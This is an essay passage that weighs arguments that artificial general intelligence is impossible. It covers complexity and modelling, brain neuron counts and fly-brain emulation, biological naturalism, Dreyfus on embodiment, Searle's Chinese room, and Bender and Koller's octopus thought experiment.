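A very small network shows what a hidden layer adds. Rosenblatt's single-layer perceptron could not output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. This formula can:

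g = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. As the sum of the inputs increases, the output rises to a peak and then falls. A larger network can add together many such peaks, of different heights and in different places, to trace almost any curve.

A person chose the numbers in this formula, and Landgrebe and Smith rightly insist that the theorem does not show that training would have found them. They add that the theorem covers only a fixed function on a bounded range, whereas natural systems keep moving outside their previous range, and that human behaviour may not be a stable function of anything.

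Landgrebe and Smith's point about stability is weaker than it looks. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, but a fixed function can do this too if its input includes what happened in between. A chatbot with fixed parameters, for example, can answer a repeated question differently depending on what the user has said since. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, also objects that they sometimes present the theorem as a limitation, as if it showed that networks can only fit curves, when the ability to fit almost any curve is remarkable.

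### Does a machine need a complete model?

Step 2 of the main argument, that AGI requires emulating a brain-like system, has attracted the most criticism. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, notes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the book sets very high standards. For self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. People do not drive that reliably, and a self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind.

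Rapaport thinks incomplete models may even be necessary. Any mind that tried to take in every detail of its surroundings would be too overwhelmed to act, so people and animals ignore most of them. He compares the book's argument to claiming that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never said AGI requires a *perfect* emulation. They say nobody can model any complex system as engineering requires, or even understands how a foraging parrot handles a new situation, so nobody can build an emulation at any level of accuracy. This reply avoids the charge of perfectionism, but it makes partial models harder to dismiss. They themselves compared a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather. Forecasts are still useful, and a partial model of intelligence could be too.

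Simon finds an ambiguity in the word "emulate", which can mean copying a particular thing or simulating something of the same kind. Meteorologists cannot predict exactly where a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate *a* hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a copy of one person that would make all of that person's choices, which would undermine hopes of living forever as a computer file. But an AGI would not have to be a copy of anyone. Simon compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce the subtle timing of a human drummer but still made music.

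Rapaport's other main objection is to the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith say they mean it in the strict mathematical sense, and give the halting problem as an example. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. According to Rapaport, they survey the existing types of model, find them all inadequate, and then cite physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue that a breakthrough is unlikely. He therefore thinks they show at most a practical impossibility.

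### How people cope with an unpredictable world

People cope well with complex systems, which is odd if nobody can predict such systems from past experience. Simon turns this into an argument he attributes to Landgrebe and Smith. The argument is that people cope with complex systems, but a computer could do so only by modelling them accurately, which is impossible, so human brains are not computers.

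He then argues that it depends on an ambiguity in "cope". If coping means mastering complex systems, as someone with accurate models could, then people do not cope. They cannot tell whether it will rain on their street a month from now, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. If coping just means muddling through with rules of thumb, then people do cope, but computers can follow rules of thumb too.

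Landgrebe and Smith replied that this was Simon's argument, not theirs, and agreed that it was flawed. But their 2026 paper defines intelligence in a way that raises the same difficulty. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence.

The human brain comes to a new situation prepared by evolution, which gave it an inductive bias, and usually by years of past experience. If the future is so unlike the past that a machine's experience is useless, a person's experience should be useless too. But if people can still learn something useful from their experience, it must contain patterns that last, and a machine might find them.

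Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so to argue that brains use these patterns in a way no machine can, they would need to identify a physical process that a computer could not imitate well enough. They have not done so, and say only that nobody can model the whole system. Their book's definition of AGI also includes any AI that copes with everyday problems with "a degree of adequacy at least similar to that of human beings", as the Astral Codex Ten review quotes it. By that definition, a machine would only have to cope about as well as people do.

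### Does training count as modelling?

Training set ChatGPT's parameters, so nobody had to write down equations for English conversation before building it. Even if people can't work out the equations of a complex system, they no longer seem to need them to model it.

Landgrebe and Smith still count a trained network as a mathematical model, in the form of one very long equation, and they do not believe that optimisation can find adequate models of complex systems any more than people can. Their position is consistent, but it requires them to show that training cannot find such models. The failure of physicists to write equations for turbulence or the brain is evidence about what people can work out by hand, not about what training can find. For that, Landgrebe and Smith must rely on their claim that no data set is an adequate sample of human behaviour.

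They expected this problem to be decisive for language. Rapaport quotes the book as saying it is impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data for a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. The number of possible conversations is astronomical, but a network that has learned general patterns does not need an example of each one. Chatbots now respond appropriately to a very wide range of new remarks. Rapaport made a similar observation about ChatGPT in 2023, though he denied that it understood what it was saying.

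Landgrebe and Smith also argue that anything running on a computer is part of a logic system, and so can adequately model only another logic system. Simon thinks this confuses a model with the machine it runs on. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce such varied patterns that people often have to run the program to find out what it will do.

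Neural networks also have some of the seven features. Simon points out that their parameters change throughout training and that training is non-ergodic, because it can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never reach the others. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program does not become a complex system just because its output resembles one. Even if that is true, it is an obstacle to AGI only if a machine must *be* complex in their sense to act intelligently, which they have not shown.

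People also regularly make things they cannot fully model. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before thermodynamics explained what limits such engines. Landgrebe and Smith joke that people can create intelligence without mathematics by having children. They would say that engineering is different, because an engineer needs a model to be sure a device will meet its requirements. But that is an argument about whether the device would be reliable, not whether it could be built. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests that the book's real lesson may be that people could build an intelligent machine but never prove it safe.

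### A prediction about new material

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training material. They want the tests to use non-ergodic data that developers have kept out of training. They also want the tests to be continually renewed and hard to optimise for.

Taken literally, the prediction is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the trillions of tokens in a training set. Users type new sequences every day, and chatbots often respond well to them.

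A more charitable reading is that machines will fail on new *kinds* of problem. This is a serious prediction, but testing it would require researchers to agree in advance on what counts as a new kind. Otherwise a sceptic could dismiss any success by saying the training data must have contained something similar. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which require test-takers to work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, are one attempt at such a test.

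Landgrebe and Smith review evidence that well-known benchmarks contain faulty questions and that some answers have leaked into training data, but they write that it would be a mistake to treat this as proof of their thesis that no machine will ever be generally intelligent. A faulty test cannot establish whether an ability is present or absent. They also concede that models continue to make measurable, though more modest, progress on tests designed to prevent such leaks. Because their thesis covers all future machines, no number of failures can prove it, though a single generally intelligent machine would refute it.

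## Does the brain contain an ingredient that cannot be copied?

Landgrebe and Smith think the obstacle to AGI is the complexity of the whole organism. Other sceptics suspect that the human brain has a specific ingredient that other brains and all machines lack. To check this, neuroscientists first had to establish what the brain contains. For decades, textbooks gave a figure of 100 billion neurons without a reliable source. In the 2000s, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a better way to count them. They dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, and counted samples under a microscope.

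### A scaled-up primate brain

The average human brain has 86 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is heavily involved in perception, planning and language. Elephants have more neurons overall, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

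| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about a third of the human number | about half the human number |

Rodents with bigger brains also have bigger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms by Herculano-Houzel's calculation. Primate neurons stay about the same size in larger brains, so a primate brain with that many neurons should weigh about as much as a human brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a 2014 paper from her group, reports that the human brain fits every known scaling rule for primates and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. The group suggests that our ancestors escaped an energy limit that still constrains the other great apes, and Herculano-Houzel thinks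 they did it by cooking their food.

The counts are less certain than they look. The 2024 review lists three studies whose averages for the human cortex are 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Estimates for whales vary even more. Researchers who counted cells in thin slices of tissue estimated that a pilot whale has over 37 billion cortical neurons, while Herculano-Houzel's group used her method to predict about 3 billion. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) acknowledges that the higher figures, if correct, would undermine the idea that the number of cortical neurons is the best predictor of cognitive ability.

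### Genes, cell types, childhood and culture

Humans differ from other apes in their DNA as well as their number of neurons. Humans have roughly 270 copies of a stretch of DNA called DUF1220, about twice as many as chimpanzees, and *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* (2014) proposes that the extra copies drove the growth of the brain. The evidence for this is mainly correlational. The evidence is more direct for ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans and their extinct relatives. When researchers put it into marmoset fetuses in 2020, the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex.

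Cell types differ less between species. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared cells from one region of the cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey. They found nearly the same cell types in humans and the other great apes, although hundreds of genes had different levels of activity in humans.

Human brains also take unusually long to mature, and the prefrontal cortex is still losing surplus connections in a person's twenties. Children spend much of this time learning from other people. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but about twice as well as either ape on social tasks such as copying a solution. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (2022) suggests that many such factors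 reinforced one another, in which case there may be no single cause.

This evidence counts against the view that people are simply apes with more neurons, but it does not point to anything a machine could not have. Engineers can give a network more units, longer training or a library of human culture, though they may not know how to make a machine learn from these as a child does.

### What the genome can and cannot hold

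Parents have to pass on whatever evolution built into the brain, and they do so mainly through the genome. The genome has three billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. Issawiki notes that the limit on what developers would have to build into an AI should be even lower, because much of the genome is junk and only some genes affect the brain.

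The genome is far too small to hold a wiring diagram of the brain. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits. A list of which neuron each synapse leads to would fill about 450 terabytes, 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must encode rules for growing a brain, and chance and experience determine most of the details. The AI equivalent is the program that trains a model, which can be short even if the trained model has a trillion parameters.

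However, the 750 megabytes leave out the cell that reads the genome. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a complete bacterial genome from chemicals, but it did nothing until they put it into an existing cell. Information theory has a way to express this dependence on the reader:

K_computer(x) ≤ K_cell(x) + c

K is the length of the shortest instructions that make a given machine produce x, and c is the length of a program that makes the computer act like a cell. This assumes that a computer can simulate a cell. The constant c might be small, because the genome already encodes the cell's proteins, but nobody knows how much chemistry the program would need.

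The figure also leaves out the womb and everything a child sees, hears and is taught, none of which has to fit in the genome. The genome bound is good evidence against an enormously complex inherited ingredient, but even a short set of instructions can be hard to find, so the bound does not show how close engineers are to finding a simple ingredient.

### How hard is one neuron to imitate?

The units in an artificial network are loosely modelled on neurons, but a real neuron does much more. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much more by training artificial networks to predict a simulated neuron's output from its input. They used a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex, stimulated its synapses at random, and recorded its voltage and spikes (the brief pulses neurons use as signals) every millisecond.

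A good match required a network with five to eight layers. One successful network had seven layers of 128 units, or about 900 artificial units for one neuron. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels that respond much more strongly when several nearby synapses are active together. When the researchers removed these from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports that networks of every depth tested imitated a human neuron less accurately than a rat neuron, and attributes this to the human neuron's larger branches and steeper NMDA responses.

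These results show that comparing a model's units with the brain's neurons one for one is misleading. The networks imitated the rat neuron well, so the results do not show that neurons are impossible to imitate. But that neuron was a simulation whose synapses never changed strength, so the experiment did not test whether a network could imitate a living neuron as it learns. It also did not establish how much of a neuron's complexity matters for thinking.

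### How much computation does a brain do?

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reviewed this question in 2020. One of his methods starts with the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes that reach synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second in total. He thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities. Running a network like Beniaguev's for every neuron would take about 10²¹.

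Copying a brain in detail could cost far more. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the operations per second needed at different levels of detail:

| What the simulation includes | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Neurons that send spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity in each part of each neuron | 10²² |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ |
| The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

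One advanced AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and the largest supercomputers exceed 10¹⁸ at higher precision. Computing power is therefore not the obstacle if the lower estimates are right, but no foreseeable computer could reach the highest ones. The estimates vary so widely mainly because nobody knows which details of the brain matter, and the best way to find out is to try copying one.

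### The fruit fly

The State of Brain Emulation Report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal processes. It defines a minimal brain emulation as one that covers nearly every neuron, follows an accurate map of the synapses and includes different cell types.

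Researchers call such a map a connectome. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of it into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron follows two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest))/T

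dg/dt = −g/τ

In this equation, v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has received. The constant T (20 milliseconds) sets how fast v fades, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how fast g fades. Each incoming spike raises g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the sending neuron is excitatory and lowers it by the same amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory. The neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts. With these settings, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The researchers chose only the 0.275 figure and took the rest from earlier work.

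Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons sent a signal to the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons previously thought to attract flies to food would suppress feeding, and experiments on live flies confirmed this. It also identified the main neurons for cleaning the antennae.

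Of the 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91% were right, but this slightly overstates how well the model did. In the largest test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model was correct for 101 types (95%), but predicting "no movement" every time would have been correct for 92. Without this test, the model's accuracy was 84%.

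The model leaves out hormone-like signalling molecules called neuropeptides, direct electrical links between cells, and internal states such as hunger. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so it poorly simulates circuits that work by releasing other neurons from constant inhibition. It also has no body and does not learn.

### The mouse cortex and the demonstrations of 2026

In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 84,000 neurons and 500 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos. In a companion study, researchers trained an artificial network on recordings of this kind, which then predicted how neurons would respond to new videos. The researchers did not reproduce any behaviour in either study. The sample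 holds about a thousandth of a mouse's 70 million neurons, and the artificial network learned from recorded activity instead of copying the wiring.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had given the fly a virtual body. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), events such as touching food stimulate the model's sensory neurons, and every 15 milliseconds the software passes the activity of a few output neurons to a simulated body with 87 joints. For example, two types of neuron control turning and another controls forward speed. The virtual fly walked, groomed itself and fed, but its brain supplied only high-level commands, which other software turned into leg movements, and the link from vision was unfinished. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model was essentially the one from 2024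 and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection to the body.

A new connectome followed later in 2026, covering the whole central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord that controls the legs. It has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code and found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The virtual fly playing Beat Saber had learned one track, made little use of what it saw and could not play others.

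In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs, to the body of a virtual fly, and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a fly, though the researchers call it "biologically meaningless". So a realistic walk is not evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain, but the experiment suggests that a machine can produce an animal's behaviour without copying the animal.

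### What stands in the way of larger brains

The State of Brain Emulation Report identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. A connectome maps the connections between neurons but does not record their activity, and nobody has yet recorded every spike across a whole brain in any animal. This lack of data is also why simulating the roundworm was still an open problem in 2025. In 2011, the researcher David Dalrymple said he would be extremely surprised if it were still open in 2020, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025).

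Mapping a neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986 and may cost close to $1 by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would still cost around $100 billion. Eon said it planned to emulate a mouse within two years, but such plans have a poor record. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that emulating a mouse or a person will take an enormous investment, but that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years.

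### Seth's biological naturalism

Some people think the missing ingredient is life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a similar view about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he argues that only living systems can be conscious, though some may not be.

He starts from the idea that the same program can run on many different computers, but a brain's "program" is hard to separate from its material. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by spreading straight through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of points. Some spikes also seem to protect neurons from harmful by-products of their metabolism.

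In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that work in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour would never change, so it seems odd to suppose that their consciousness would fade. Seth doubts that silicon parts could match neurons exactly, and if he is right, the experiment proves little.

His positive argument is that brains evolved to keep bodies alive. He thinks the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives, including those from the heart and gut, and that these predictions make up conscious experience. He uses the "free energy principle", a theory that describes living things as minimising a kind of surprise, to trace this process down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves.

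Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do. A computer that simulates a chess player well enough is actually playing chess, whereas a simulated storm makes nothing wet. He therefore accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as intelligence, whether or not the machine feels anything. He raises the possibility that some biological forms of intelligence can never be simulated, but offers no proof. He also says his case for biological naturalism could be entirely wrong.

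### Replies to Seth

In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes biological naturalism but not the theory of prediction it is based on. He points out that a male funnel-web spider can live for years in its den with few surprises, but has to go out and face uncertainty to mate. A coral releases its eggs and sperm into the sea and never learns whether it did so at the right time. He concludes that animals act to get things done, and that prediction serves action rather than the reverse.

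In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living things only *so far*. Engineers already build robots with bodies and chips that work continuously instead of in discrete steps. If one of these properties is the basis of consciousness, a suitable machine could be conscious. If biological naturalists respond by pointing to whatever properties machines still lack, they are choosing those properties only because machines lack them.

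Philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a different difficulty in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* If two systems learn, talk, plan and cooperate equally well, but only the living one is conscious, consciousness would seem to have no important psychological role. A biological naturalist can avoid this conclusion by saying that consciousness contributes something to thought. But then machines without it should fail at some task, and researchers can look for that failure.

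### Uncopied or impossible to copy?

The fly model omits neuropeptides, which probably explains some of its errors. But neuropeptides are ordinary molecules, and the model leaves them out because researchers lack the measurements to include them. The same is true of nitric oxide, whose spread physicists can already describe with equations. The absence of these molecules from the model is not evidence that they cannot be copied.

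An ingredient of the brain would be non-replicable in the sense that matters for AGI only if it met two conditions. First, human intelligence would have to depend on it, so that people without it could no longer do certain tasks. Second, some reason in physics or mathematics would have to prevent any machine from containing it or doing the same job by other means. Penrose's non-computable physics would meet the second condition if it existed, but nothing in the neuron counts, the genome or the fly experiments comes close to meeting it.

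Still, if emulations kept failing at the same task however much detail researchers added, while living tissue succeeded, that would be a reason to suspect that living tissue does something computers cannot. Even then, if the ingredient turned out to be living matter, a machine might be able to contain it, and only machines made entirely of silicon would lack it. Nobody has made a living cell from scratch, as Seth points out, but engineers can grow cells and build with them. Companies already sell devices in which living neurons grow on a chip and exchange signals with a computer.

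## Can a machine without a body or understanding act intelligently?

Even a machine that could do everything neurons do might lack something people get from living in the world. A child learns what a hammer is by handling one among people who use them, while an LLM learns about hammers mostly from text. Some critics conclude that a machine without this experience cannot act intelligently. Others conclude only that it cannot understand what it is doing, which might be true even if it never made a mistake.

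### Dreyfus on skills and rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument that intelligence requires a body. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and the next year he gave it a critical report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Fjelland (2020) recounts in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* that the leaders of RAND's AI project called the report nonsense and did not want it published. When RAND finally released it, it became the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he reissued with a new introduction in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

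Dreyfus thought AI researchers relied on assumptions they had never tested. They assumed that the mind works by applying rules to symbols, and that the world consists of separate facts that mean the same in every context. He objected that nobody can apply a rule without knowing when it applies. Drivers should stop at a red light, but not if a police officer waves them through. A programmer can add a rule about police officers, but the officer may be waving at someone else, and the list of exceptions never ends. Dreyfus argued that people don't need the list because their bodies, their needs and the culture they grew up in make the relevant things stand out.

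Dreyfus drew his main evidence from human skills. Learner drivers change gear at the speed their instructor gave them, while experienced drivers go by the sound and feel of the car. He and his brother Stuart argued that experts no longer follow rules, and that they perform like less skilled people when they try to state rules. This would explain why expert systems often disappointed their buyers.

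Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, illustrates the point with an example from the scientist Michael Polanyi. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the turn that restores balance has a curvature of

1/R = g tan θ / v²

where R is the radius of the turn, θ is the angle of lean, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and learning it would not make them ride better. But an engineer could program the formula into a bicycle that balances itself. So a skill that its owner cannot put into words may still have a description that someone else can find, or that a machine can learn.

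### Networks that learn without written rules

Fjelland admits that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, makes Dreyfus's argument look obsolete. Strong Go players can often say only that a position has "good shape". AlphaGo learned from 150,000 games between competent players and then from games against earlier versions of itself, so nobody had to define good shape.

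Dreyfus, whose remarks on chess programs had aged badly, was more careful about neural networks. In his 1992 introduction he agreed that they avoid the problem of writing rules, but he expected them to generalise poorly. He thought they would need inductive biases like a person's, and suspected that this would take a network with roughly the size, structure and initial wiring of a human brain. To learn from its own experience as people do, the network would also need human desires and emotions, and a body that moved and got hurt as ours does. He made a similar argument in a 2007 essay. He died in 2017, the year before OpenAI released its first GPT model.

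Dreyfus showed how a network can learn the wrong pattern with a story about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Nobody has traced the original experiment, and the story may be a legend. Fjelland gives a modern example, a system that told wolves from huskies with 90% accuracy by detecting snow. The researchers had deliberately chosen pictures that would cause this fault, to see whether people would notice it. Networks also make such mistakes by accident, but that does not show that only a body could prevent them.

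LLMs are good evidence that a machine can generalise in a fairly human way without a human body, at least in language. Chatbots can now work out which kind of pen is meant in "The box was in the pen", the example Bar-Hillel used against machine translation. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, whose sense of what was relevant shaped what they wrote. Text captures much less of a plumber's manual skill, so Dreyfus's argument is stronger for physical work.

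### Fjelland's extension to AGI

Fjelland still thinks Dreyfus was right. Go is an idealised world in which a few rules determine everything that can happen, whereas AGI would have to cope with the world people live in. He argues that AGI is impossible in principle because computers are "not in the world", meaning they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act on their surroundings.

His main example is causation. If smokers get cancer more often than other people, then

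P(cancer | smoking) > P(cancer | no smoking)

But whenever this is true, P(smoking | cancer) > P(smoking | no cancer) is also true, so we can't tell from the figures alone which of the two causes the other. Fjelland argues that to find out, someone has to intervene, for example by removing the suspected cause to see whether the effect disappears.

Fjelland cites the physician John Snow, who investigated cholera in London in the 1850s. Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 households among customers of a company that took its water from a polluted part of the Thames, and 37 per 10,000 among a rival company's customers. This case weakens Fjelland's argument, because Snow inferred the cause by comparing households that he had not assigned to either company. Fjelland adds that an epidemic ended after Snow had a suspect pump closed, but cases there were already falling.

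A machine can also learn from the many human interventions that books and scientific papers describe. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network only to imitate an experimenter. It could then run its own experiments and use the results to identify causal links that were absent from its training. AI agents also intervene in the world in a limited way when they change code and rerun it to see what happens.

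Fjelland predicted that computers could not pass the full Turing test because they understand nothing. He tested Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual Turing-test competition five times. It correctly told him whose hand each of them would hold in a handshake and called the question dumb, but could not explain why. Mitsuku relied largely on replies its developer had written by hand, so it was the kind of program Dreyfus's argument fits best. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a test in which judges talked to a person and a machine for five minutes. The judges picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a human persona, as the person 73% of the time. Judges might still identify it as a machine in a longer test, but this result counts against Fjelland's prediction.

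Fjelland also retells a story by the writer Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist whose terrified patients keep getting worse. The story makes sense only when we learn that the psychiatrist's office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Fjelland concludes that we understand people by sharing a world with them, and that analysing their brain chemistry would not help. But the fact that explains the story fits into one sentence, and a machine given that sentence can use it to interpret what the patients say.

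### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle asked a different question in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was responding to claims about programs that answered questions about short stories. One story was about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a good program would answer no. Some researchers held that such a program understood the story. Searle replied with a thought experiment:

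1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions in English.
2. People outside pass him a story and some questions, all in Chinese.
3. He identifies the symbols by their shapes alone and follows the instructions to choose other symbols, which he passes back.
4. The instructions are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's.
5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
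6. A computer running the same program does nothing that the man does not do, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the man's brain would be running a second mind, which understands Chinese although the man does not. Searle found this absurd, but its absurdity may come from imagining a small rule book, and few people have reliable intuitions about much larger systems. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, which would take a man doing one operation a second over 6,000 years.

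Supporters of the "robot reply" would put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols connect to real things. Searle pointed out that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough by itself. He then imagined the man inside the robot. The cameras send him more symbols and the symbols he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know what any of the symbols are for. On this view, a body would not give a program understanding either, so Searle's argument does not support Dreyfus's.

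The thought experiment gives no reason to expect machines to perform badly, because step 4 assumes that the room performs perfectly. Searle also accepted that a machine could understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine and thought that an artificial one with the same causal powers could think too. He denied only that running the right program would be enough for understanding.

*Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) argues that Searle fails to distinguish competence with meaning from conscious awareness of it. Nobody denies that the man in the Chinese room lacks this awareness, but the system might still have the competence. If so, some of the dispute is about how to use the word "understanding".

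### The octopus under the sea

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar idea to language models in a 2020 paper. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the paper to a long Twitter argument in 2018 and notes that the paper won a prize at the field's main conference. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), disputes about meaning and understanding reached a critical point with this paper.

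Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. To understand an expression is to work out the speaker's intention. They argue that a system that sees only expressions has no way to learn how they relate to intentions.

In one thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns. One day it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders, pretending to be the other. It manages small talk, and when the islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply with general praise. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to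 make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and gives no useful help.

Bender and Koller expected a lack of meaning to affect behaviour, as the bear example shows. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and it did not produce useful advice. It also answered incorrectly when they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

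A few weeks before the conference, OpenAI published results for GPT-3, a much larger model of the same kind. When given a few examples, it solved every two-digit addition problem in the test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Its developers found fewer than 1% of the three-digit problems in its training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But it solved only about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones, far fewer than someone who had mastered addition would. Later models do much better, especially if they write out the steps or use a calculator. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, but this is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller because developers train them on human feedback and often on images as well as text.

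Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to an early astronomer. Astronomers saw lights moving across the sky long before they knew why, and many theories fitted what they saw. The best Earth-centred models, which used circles upon circles, at first made better predictions than Copernicus's model. Astronomers still found better theories by looking for simpler ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. Kepler did much of this using someone else's observations. Guerzhoy suggests that the octopus might likewise look for the simplest world that would explain the messages, starting with regular events such as tides. He thinks Bender and Koller were wrong about arithmetic because they did not allow for inductive biases that help a model find the process behind its data.

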